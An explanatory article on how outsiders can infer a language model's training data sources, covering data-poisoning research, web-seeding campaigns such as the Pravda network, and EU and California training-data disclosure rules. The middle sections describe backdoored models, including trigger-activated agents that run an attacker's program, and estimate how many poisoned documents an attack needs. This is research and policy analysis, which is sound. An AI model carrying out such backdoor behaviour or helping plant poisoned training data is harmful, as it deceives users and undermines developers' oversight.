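# Reconnaissance against machine learning pipelines: how outsiders identify a model's training data and feedback sources, and what secrecy can hide

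## What data goes into a model, and what would an attacker want to know about it?

In computer security, reconnaissance means gathering information about a target before attacking it. An attacker targeting a machine learning model may want to know where its training data come from. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from trillions of words that its developer collects from the web, public datasets, paid workers and its own users. Commercial developers mostly describe this material in broad terms and keep the exact sources to themselves, but outsiders can still work out a good deal. Someone who knows where a developer gets its data knows, at least roughly, where to put material so that the next model learns from it, an attack that security researchers call data poisoning.

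### From web page to chatbot

Wren is an imaginary chatbot, but every step a company would take to build it has a counterpart in real systems. One of the best documented of these is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its training data along with its models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for nearly every stage.

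Wren's developer first collects data from the web using a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically and identifies itself to each site with a name called the user agent. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, and Anthropic's is called ClaudeBot. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, ClaudeBot follows industry practice on robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a site, and does not access password-protected pages.

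The developer also takes pages that someone else has already fetched. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages, is one of the main sources for language models, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. It is the only large public dataset that OpenAI names in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the equivalent for Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data.

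Public datasets of that kind are collections that other people have cleaned and packaged for download, and many of them are drawn from Common Crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones and similar devices, lists three well-known web datasets that all derive from Common Crawl, and Wikipedia also appeared twice in the pooled sources. Removing the duplicates shrank the pool by 11.6 per cent. One web page may therefore reach Wren by several routes, and an attacker who learns the name of a single dataset learns less than it seems. Developers also add private material. Anthropic, for example, mentions licensed datasets and physical texts that it acquired.

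Most of the data collected for a model is discarded before training. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules on length, repetition, spam and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of copies, cut the total to 9.7 billion, and exact copies accounted for most of that drop. A classifier then scored each remaining page on how closely it resembled collections of questions, answers and chats. The team used these scores and a sorting by topic to choose the final mix, which drew on 3.15 billion web documents.

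The remaining text is Wren's pre-training data. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion that the team had selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering.

A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the beginning of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

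Post-training fixes this with much smaller sets of data. Lambert divides it into three methods:

- Instruction fine-tuning uses written examples, each of them a request with a good reply.
- Preference fine-tuning uses preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person or another model judged better. In the classic version, developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgements and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well.
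- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks that a program can mark, such as a maths problem with a known answer.

People supply much of this material. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms, whose job includes picking the better of the model's answers. OpenAI and its vendors have had experienced professionals write examples of the work they do. Some of the material also comes from other models. OpenAI generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among others.

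Once Wren is in public use, its users become a source of data for the next version. Anthropic may train on a chat if the user sends feedback on it, such as with the thumbs buttons, or has otherwise allowed it. OpenAI may use conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, subject to each user's privacy settings.

Wren can also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question. The model uses the fetched text for that one answer, and its parameters, the numbers set by training, don't change. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on factual questions with a search tool and again with no tools, to separate what the model could find from what it had learned. An outsider studying a closed chatbot has to make the same separation with less information. If Wren quotes this morning's newspaper, it has almost certainly just fetched it, so the quotation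 is no evidence about the training data.

### Reconnaissance in the ATLAS catalogue

The usual reference for such attacks is *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. *ATLAS* sorts attacks into tactics, the attacker's aims, and techniques, the means of achieving them. It defines the tactic of reconnaissance as attackers' attempts, active or passive, to "gather information about the AI system they can use to plan future operations". Its examples are details of the victim's AI capabilities and research. They do not include training data, but the definition is broad enough to cover it.

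MITRE's separate entry on datasets describes adversaries who collect public datasets from cloud storage or the victim's own websites and use them to tailor an attack. These may be datasets the victim uses or merely ones that are representative of what it uses. Even if Wren's developer never revealed which cleaned version of Common Crawl it trained on, an attacker could download another version and expect it to closely resemble the one Wren was trained on.

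PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists the parent of this entry under a neighbouring tactic, Resource Development. On that reading, working out which dataset Wren uses counts as reconnaissance and downloading it as preparation.

Interest in the data came rather late. Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, adapted a standard list of the phases of a computer intrusion to machine learning, with reconnaissance first. His attacker asks which model the target uses, whether it has defenses against the planned attack, and whether it is based on an open-source project. None of these questions concerns the source of the training data. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, examined 89 attack scenarios, some of them from ATLAS, and described reconnaissance as a search through the victim's public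 research and public machine learning artifacts, such as development tools.

### Four things an attacker may want to know

"Where do Wren's data come from?" is several questions, and an outsider can answer one of them well without being able to answer the rest.

The most basic thing an attacker would want to know is which sources the developer uses. OpenAI says the domains it crawled most for GPT-6 Astra include patent and research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", but it doesn't name the sites. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often don't disclose the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline or the sources they rejected, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

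An attacker would also want to know which version of each source the developer took, and when. Wikipedia changes every minute, but a model learns from a copy made on a particular day. Developers tend to announce a single knowledge cut-off for the whole model, such as June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. The dates that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3 show how much a single date can leave out. The last column of the table shows who can add new material to each source.

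| Source in Olmo 3 | Share of pre-training tokens | Collected up to | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 76.1% | December 2024 | Anyone whose web page the crawl reaches |
| Science PDFs | 13.6% | December 2024 | Anyone who can post a PDF on the sites crawled, mostly academic ones |
| FineMath (maths pages from Common Crawl) | 2.6% | September 2024 | Anyone who publishes a page of maths teaching |
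| arXiv papers | 0.9% | April 2023 | Registered authors, subject to moderation |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | March 2023 | Any editor, until another editor reverts the change |

Code from GitHub makes up nearly all the rest. A sentence added to Wikipedia in 2024 came too late for Olmo 3's Wikipedia copy, but it could still have entered the data through Common Crawl if a crawler had fetched that page or a mirror of it. Published dates can also be confusing. OpenAI gives the period of its own crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company did not exist until December 2015. Presumably the range covers pages that others had already archived.

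An attacker would also like to know how much of a source survives filtering. For Olmo 3, 1.2 per cent of the web documents in the initial pool reached the final mix. That figure understates the chance that any given text was included, because deduplication removes copies, and the text survives as long as one copy does. About 15 per cent of documents passed the filtering rules, and about a third of the deduplicated pool went into the mix. Ignoring losses to deduplication, an average page therefore had perhaps a 5 per cent chance of inclusion, and a tidy page in English surely had a better one.

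This rough estimate applies only to Olmo 3. The *MobileLLM-R2* developers trained no quality classifier of their own, so what they kept will differ. The share may also change across the field. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on an unfiltered Common Crawl pool than on the output of any of five filters. These models were small by commercial standards, trained on the same data repeatedly, and were judged by how well they predicted other text. If large developers reached the same conclusion, they could loosen their filters from one release to the next without telling outsiders.

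An attacker would also want to know who can change each source. A licensed newspaper archive may be a well-known part of Wren's training data and still be of little use to an attacker, since only the newspaper can change it. A public web page can be more useful because outsiders may be able to change it. Human feedback falls between the two, because any user can press a thumbs button but only hired workers fill in the preference ratings. Even data labelled by hired workers may be exposed to tampering. MITRE points out that private datasets often pass through outside labelling services, where an adversary could alter the labels.

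An attacker who wants to influence Wren needs reasonably good answers to all four questions. If they can edit the right source but guess the wrong date, the copy won't include their edit. Even if they get both right, a filter may remove the text. A developer can therefore name Common Crawl as a source and still withhold details that an attacker would need.

### Watching and probing

Some reconnaissance is passive, meaning that the outsider never contacts the target. An outsider can read Wren's technical papers, go through court filings or take apart a tokenizer that the developer has released, all without the developer knowing. Looking up Wren's crawler in the visitor logs of one's own website is also passive, because the crawler initiated the contact.

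Active reconnaissance means doing something to the system and watching the response. MITRE uses the name Active Scanning only for techniques that interact directly with the victim's system, such as scanning for open network ports or sending an email to see whether an AI agent answers it. To learn about training data, an outsider might similarly question a chatbot in the hope that it will repeat something it learned, or place marked text on a web page to see whether a model later reproduces it. An outsider might also sign up as a paid rater to see what the tasks look like.

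The difference matters to a defender mainly because probing leaves traces. Wren's developer has a record of every question, usually tied to an account, but no record of who read its papers. The border is blurry, because even a seemingly passive step like downloading a public dataset may, as MITRE observes, reveal something about the downloader if the victim hosts the files.

People other than attackers also use these methods. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, graded Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 on its clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness less than two weeks after the release (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Novelists and newspapers look for signs of their own work in models, journalists investigate models on the public's behalf, and competitors want to know how the models were made.

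Outsiders who investigate a model's training data do not all need the same evidence. A rights holder has to show that a particular work was used to train an existing model, and the proof may have to satisfy a court. An attacker who wants to plant something needs only a decent guess about what data the developer will collect in the future, so evidence too weak for a lawsuit may be enough.

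## How much does knowing the sources help an attacker?

Knowing where Wren's data come from can help an attacker decide what to write and where to put it. Most security research on attackers' knowledge has focused on what to write. For language models, recent experiments suggest that getting the text into the training data is harder than writing it.

### The FAIL model

Researchers have often sorted attackers into "white-box" ones, who know everything about a model, and "black-box" ones, who know little beyond its answers. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found these labels too rigid. A real attacker might know a malware detector's design but not the files it learned from. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four separate dimensions:

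- Features are the properties of an item that the model looks at, such as the permissions an Android app requests. The attacker may know all of them or only some.
- Algorithm is the learning method. An attacker who doesn't know it has to substitute another.
- Instances are the labelled training examples that the attacker has. They may be part of the real training set or merely resemble it.
- Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can change.

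An attacker in this framework builds a stand-in for the victim's model from what they know, designs poisoned items that work on the stand-in, and hopes they also work on the victim's model. Because the framework separates the kinds of knowledge an attacker can have, researchers can remove one at a time and measure how much less effective the attack becomes.

Suciu's team varied what the attacker knew in an attack meant to get one particular malicious app past an Android malware detector. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded half the time. An attacker with a tenth of the training examples succeeded 27 per cent of the time, and one who had none of the originals but had collected a similar number of other apps succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Hiding 40 per cent of the features reduced success more, to 12 per cent. On an image classifier, an attacker with 70 per cent of the training images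 succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one with all of them. For that system, the team concluded that keeping the training examples secret gave only "limited resilience".

Limits on what an attacker can change could protect a system even from an attacker who knew everything about it. One system tested used tweets and public databases of known software flaws to predict which flaws criminals would exploit. The simulated attacker could post tweets but couldn't edit the databases, and succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

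These results come from small classifiers and carry over to Wren only in part. A language model reads ordinary text, so it has few secret features, and its learning method is probably a variant of a published one. The remaining limits on an attacker are what they know about the training data and how much of it they can change. The researchers also put the poisoned items into the training set themselves, so knowing the other examples only helped their attacker design the poison, whereas someone attacking Wren would also have to get it into the training set from outside.

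### About 250 documents

Earlier studies usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data was enough for three of four attacks to have measurable effects after post-training. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could realistically place.

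In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all of the larger ones, learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest size. This is a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The other half were versions of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double the usual data. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each dataset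 and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the models that gibberish follows the trigger. The researchers could measure this fairly harmless behaviour without any post-training by using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly damaged.

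The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and the models still wrote normally without it. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data, about 600 times less than the 0.1 per cent in earlier work. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

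Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that carried a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) partly supports this. In its tests on adapters, which are small add-ons that customise an existing model, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

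The study has some limits. Olmo 3 was trained on more than 20 times as many tokens as the study's largest model. The pre-training experiments covered only gibberish and language switching, and none of those models went through realistic post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. According to Anthropic's summary, the pattern may also not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Press accounts tend to omit these limits. For example, Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports only that no more than 250 tampered documents will open a backdoor in a large language model.

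### Harder behaviours in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more realistic attack. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. The attacker knew nothing about the model, its tokenizer, its data mix or its post-training, and could only add documents.

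With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked in the five set-ups tested. With 2,500, it worked on 0 to 1.4 per cent of prompts in the main tests, even though the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if it worked once. At 0.1 per cent of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 93 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of symbols.

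So the number of documents needed is not always 250. It is harder to tell whether each behaviour has its own fixed number, because Hu and colleagues ran most of the smaller doses only once and the results were noisy. For example, with the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave 21 per cent success in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but under 1 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model.

Studies also disagree about how well poison survives post-training. In Hu's experiments the backdoor survived, and larger models were more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a different kind of poison, claims that favoured one company over its rival, and found that smaller models, not larger ones, kept more of the effect after post-training. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the heaviest dose shifted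 preferences by 19 percentage points before post-training and by under 3 points afterwards. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but the same method barely weakened Hu's. So neither attackers nor developers can be sure whether a backdoor will survive post-training.

For an attacker who wants to make Wren worse at everything, share still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with varying amounts of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

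Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and ε is the poisoned share of the data. C and a vary with model size and training length. If Wren's developer doubles the clean data while the amount of poison stays the same, ε roughly halves and the damage falls by a factor of about 2^a. A vandal therefore has to add more poison as the dataset grows to do the same damage, while an attacker planting a simple backdoor apparently does not.

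### What secrecy is worth

Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in Wren's training data, and each document they publish has a probability p of ending up there. If they publish N documents, an average of N × p will be included, so they need to publish about 250/p. Graf and colleagues use the same formula.

The probability p combines the chances that Wren's developer collects the source, that the copy it takes includes the new text, and that the filters keep it. Reconnaissance can improve all three. An attacker with good reconnaissance might have a p of 0.5 and need to publish 500 documents, while one who is mostly guessing might have a p of 0.001 and need 250,000. In this example, secrecy multiplies the attacker's work by 500. Harder behaviours raise both totals but leave the ratio the same. If the attack needed 50,000 surviving documents, the first attacker would have to publish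 100,000 and the second 50 million.

| Chance that a document gets in (p) | Documents to publish (250/p) | Basis for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | Assumed, for a well-informed attacker |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | Rough estimate for an average web page in Olmo 3 |
| 0.0013 | About 190,000 | Measured by Graf and colleagues for comments on random web pages |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | Assumed, for an attacker who is guessing |

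The measured figure comes from a simulation, because posting poisoned comments on real websites could have harmed people. Graf's team found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and replaced comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. Text-extraction software kept 72 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 per cent. The real chance may be lower, because all these pages were already in Common Crawl and some sites block automated posting.

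Much of that low probability isn't due to secrecy. Anyone can see whether a page has a comment section, and an attacker who skips pages without one has a p of about 4 per cent. They would need around 6,300 attempts instead of 190,000, without learning anything about the developer. Filters are easier to keep secret. If a developer publishes them, as Olmo 3's did, an attacker can test text against them before posting it. Graf and colleagues warn about this but haven't measured how much it would help.

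The formula gives only an average, so an attacker who publishes exactly 250/p documents will fall short about half the time if each document survives or fails independently. To be 95 per cent sure of success, they would need about 540 documents instead of 500, or 277,000 instead of 250,000. Allowing for bad luck alone therefore raises the number by only about a tenth.

Documents are rarely collected independently, though. Pages on one website tend to be included or left out together, because a developer may block the whole site or its crawler may be unable to read it. If all 500 documents are on a site that has a 50% chance of being collected, the attacker gets either 500 or none, and adding pages to the site won't improve the odds. Deduplication may also reduce thousands of copies to one. An attacker would need varied text on many sites, which takes more work than the formula implies.

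Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. It argues that attackers struggle mainly to get any material included, and much less to get enough documents in. Still, one giant page may not work as well as 250 separate ones. In the language-switching experiments, the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them arrived in the same training step.

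The fixed threshold is also doubtful, both because some behaviours are harder to plant and because a document can lose its poison before the model trains on it. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

Lastly, the formula assumes that nobody notices the campaign. Suppose each published document has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading someone to discover and remove the entire campaign. A campaign of 500 documents then has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying hidden, but one of 250,000 has only about an 8 per cent chance. Under this assumption, keeping the sources secret hinders the attacker by more than the 500-fold increase in work, because it also makes discovery much more likely.

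### Seeding the web without a target

An attacker who knows Wren's sources can make a few well-timed changes, for example by editing a page just before a dataset's snapshot or buying an expired domain that a dataset still links to. An attacker who can publish automatically may not bother with reconnaissance. They can put material wherever crawlers go and wait for any developer to collect it.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is far more than 250, but the numbers aren't comparable, because Pravda wants to change what models say about whole subjects rather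 than plant a trigger. Nobody has established how many articles such a change takes. The lab couldn't test for an effect because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

Older campaigns had mixed results. The lab gave Llama the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would continue them. Llama reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not do this for Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, but models also learn from text they can't reproduce, so the test can't show whether Llama was trained on them.

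A Chinese network called Glassbridge failed for a simpler reason. Many of its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive has those pages without their text. The operators could have avoided this by learning how the crawler works, which is public information. The press releases on Glassbridge sites don't depend on JavaScript, however, and DFRLab found that they had reached the Llama model.

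Planting content online can also work without any training. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by Schneier, quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and posted it on his own website. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the piece's title, that speed suggests the chatbots retrieved the page from the web rather than learning the ranking in training.

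Protesters have also taken up seeding. A campaign called Poison Fountain asks website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to AI crawlers, according to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. Red Hot Cyber reports that the campaign also encourages visitors to store and spread the data, and that its organisers have no faith in regulation. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a wider movement to make chatbots too unreliable to use.

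Keeping Wren's sources secret does little to stop people who never tried to learn them. The Register reports that the October 2025 study inspired the protesters' Poison Fountain, but the models in that study wrote normally unless they saw the trigger. Halder and colleagues found that making a model worse in general depends on the poisoned share of its data, and a few hundred documents are a tiny share of a web crawl. That share is easier to raise in a language with little text online, and Graf and colleagues warn that developers of models for such languages are particularly exposed.

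## What do papers, laws and court cases reveal about training data?

The easiest way to find out what data Wren was trained on is to read what its developer has published. Developers disclose some details voluntarily, for example in technical papers. European and Californian law now also require them to describe their data, and a lawsuit can force them to disclose details that aren't in any paper or official form.

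### Two model papers

The Allen Institute's account of Olmo 3 is one of the most complete of its kind. It lists the sources of the training data, with the share and collection date of each, and reports how many documents each round of filtering removed. The institute also released the data, so anyone can check whether it includes a particular page.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that it released in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes precisely how the models work. For example, the larger one has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, and training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The card describes the training data in four sentences and names no website, dataset or supplier. OpenAI pre-trained the models on a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens, with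 a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", with a knowledge cut-off of June 2024, and post-trained them on "a wide range of problems from coding, math, science, and more".

In the remaining sentence, OpenAI says it removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o, a model from the previous year. This weakly suggests that parts of the company's data pipeline carry over from one model to the next, in which case facts about an old model may still hold for a new one. Outsiders have inferred more from the gpt-oss weights than from the model card.

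Even a detailed paper describes data that is already old. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia was more than two and a half years old when the paper came out, and the gpt-oss model card appeared 14 months after that model's cut-off. The delay matters mainly to an attacker, who has to guess whether the developer will use the same sources again.

Most large developers' disclosures are closer to those for gpt-oss than to those for Olmo. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions about how companies acquire data and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

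However, companies also tended to score badly on data before those changes, in 2023 and 2024, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a website by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index. Among the six companies scored in all three years, OpenAI dropped from second place to sixth and Meta from first to fifth, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. A company's openness about one model is therefore a poor guide to what it will publish about the next.

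### The European form

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training. Providers may leave out material that the model retrieves while answering questions, unless the model also learns from it.

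How much a provider must reveal depends on the kind of source:

- For public datasets, the provider names and links to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type (text, images, audio or video) used in training. A general description is enough for the others.
- For websites that the provider crawled itself, it names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10 per cent of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
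- For data licensed from rights holders, it states only whether it has such deals and what types of data they cover.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if these are already public.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that generated the material, if those models are on the market.

Data from hired raters fall under "other sources", for which a narrative description is enough. The names of annotation companies therefore tend to become public in other ways, such as leaks.

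Wikipedia and arXiv each made up less than 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pre-training tokens. Under the 3 per cent rule, a developer with a similar mix could lawfully leave both unnamed. Yet anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers often give such well-regarded text extra weight. The rule was evidently written with large rights holders in mind, and the disclosures it requires give little indication of which sources are easiest to tamper with.

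Providers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works. They report the size of their text data in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters in the top band. The Commission says it weighed the public's interest against trade secrets for each item on the form and wanted to protect exactly how providers select their data.

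The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the rule during the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month, the Commission used its powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

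### What companies filed in Europe

Early in 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models still had no summaries. Many summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AIAL, the Dublin group that graded the summary for Claude Opus 5, reviewed public summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None of the providers it covered had listed the websites they crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes dated archives, so the date would let an outsider look up which pages a model could have seen.

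AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that by early December the group had found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models lacked one. One of the 46 is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the duty took effect. Small and publicly funded developers earned the best grades. One pair of Pleias models got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+.

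OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a day before the model's release. The company completed most of the form but revealed little.

| What the form requires | What OpenAI entered for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Amount of text, in one of three bands | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Name of and link to each large public dataset | Text from Common Crawl, with no version or link |
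| Whether it has licensing deals with rights holders: yes or no | "Other", a box that the official form does not have |
| Description of private datasets that are not publicly known | A "diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| The top 10 per cent of crawled domain names | Kinds of website, with no names |
| Models used to make synthetic data | Three GPT models, plus unnamed internal and third-party ones |

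OpenAI ticked boxes to show that it used public datasets of images, audio and video as well as text, but the only large dataset it listed is Common Crawl's text. If the list is complete, no public image dataset exceeded 3 per cent of the total, so OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the list is incomplete.

The Commission's wording on domain names gives companies some room to argue. The form requires providers to list the domains and suggests a downloadable file. The accompanying notice, however, refers to a summary of the list in "summarised narrative form", which is roughly what OpenAI supplied. A footnote in the notice describes the requirement as a list, so the stricter reading looks better supported. According to AIAL, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is investigating the summaries. Its decision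 will determine whether they ever become specific.

The European summaries are at least current. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for any of the data, less than a month before the model's release. Providers that keep training a model on new data must normally update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. OpenAI says its description of the types and quantities of data applies to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra. An outsider can take that as a sign that the data will stay similar, but won't be able to tell what changed between two versions.

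### California's version

Since 1 January 2026, a California law called AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The law covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the 12 topics that developers must cover. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also state when the data was collected and first used, and disclose any use of synthetic data. Some security, aviation and defence systems are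 exempt, but small companies and open-weight models are not.

The statute's wording, "sources or owners", could reveal more than the European form, which lets providers leave most licensors unnamed. But the statute requires only a "high-level summary", with no standard form, no rule about domain names and no penalty of its own. To enforce it, the state would probably have to sue under its unfair competition law.

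Companies have filed very general statements. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words and names no dataset. It says OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. OpenAI had already published GPT-3 in 2020, so the second date presumably refers only to systems that fall under the law. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes its sources as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, which would be true of almost any developer's sources.

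Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers are not taking the law seriously. He noticed that Anthropic's filing had the headings and bold-labelled bullet points typical of a document written by Claude. This is some evidence of low effort, though a chatbot could also format an accurate list of sources. The first filings may set the standard for the rest. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would post, and expects those developers to post similar disclosures.

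Three days before the law took effect, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop California from enforcing it. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, that it is too vague, and that forcing the company to disclose trade secrets amounts to taking its property.

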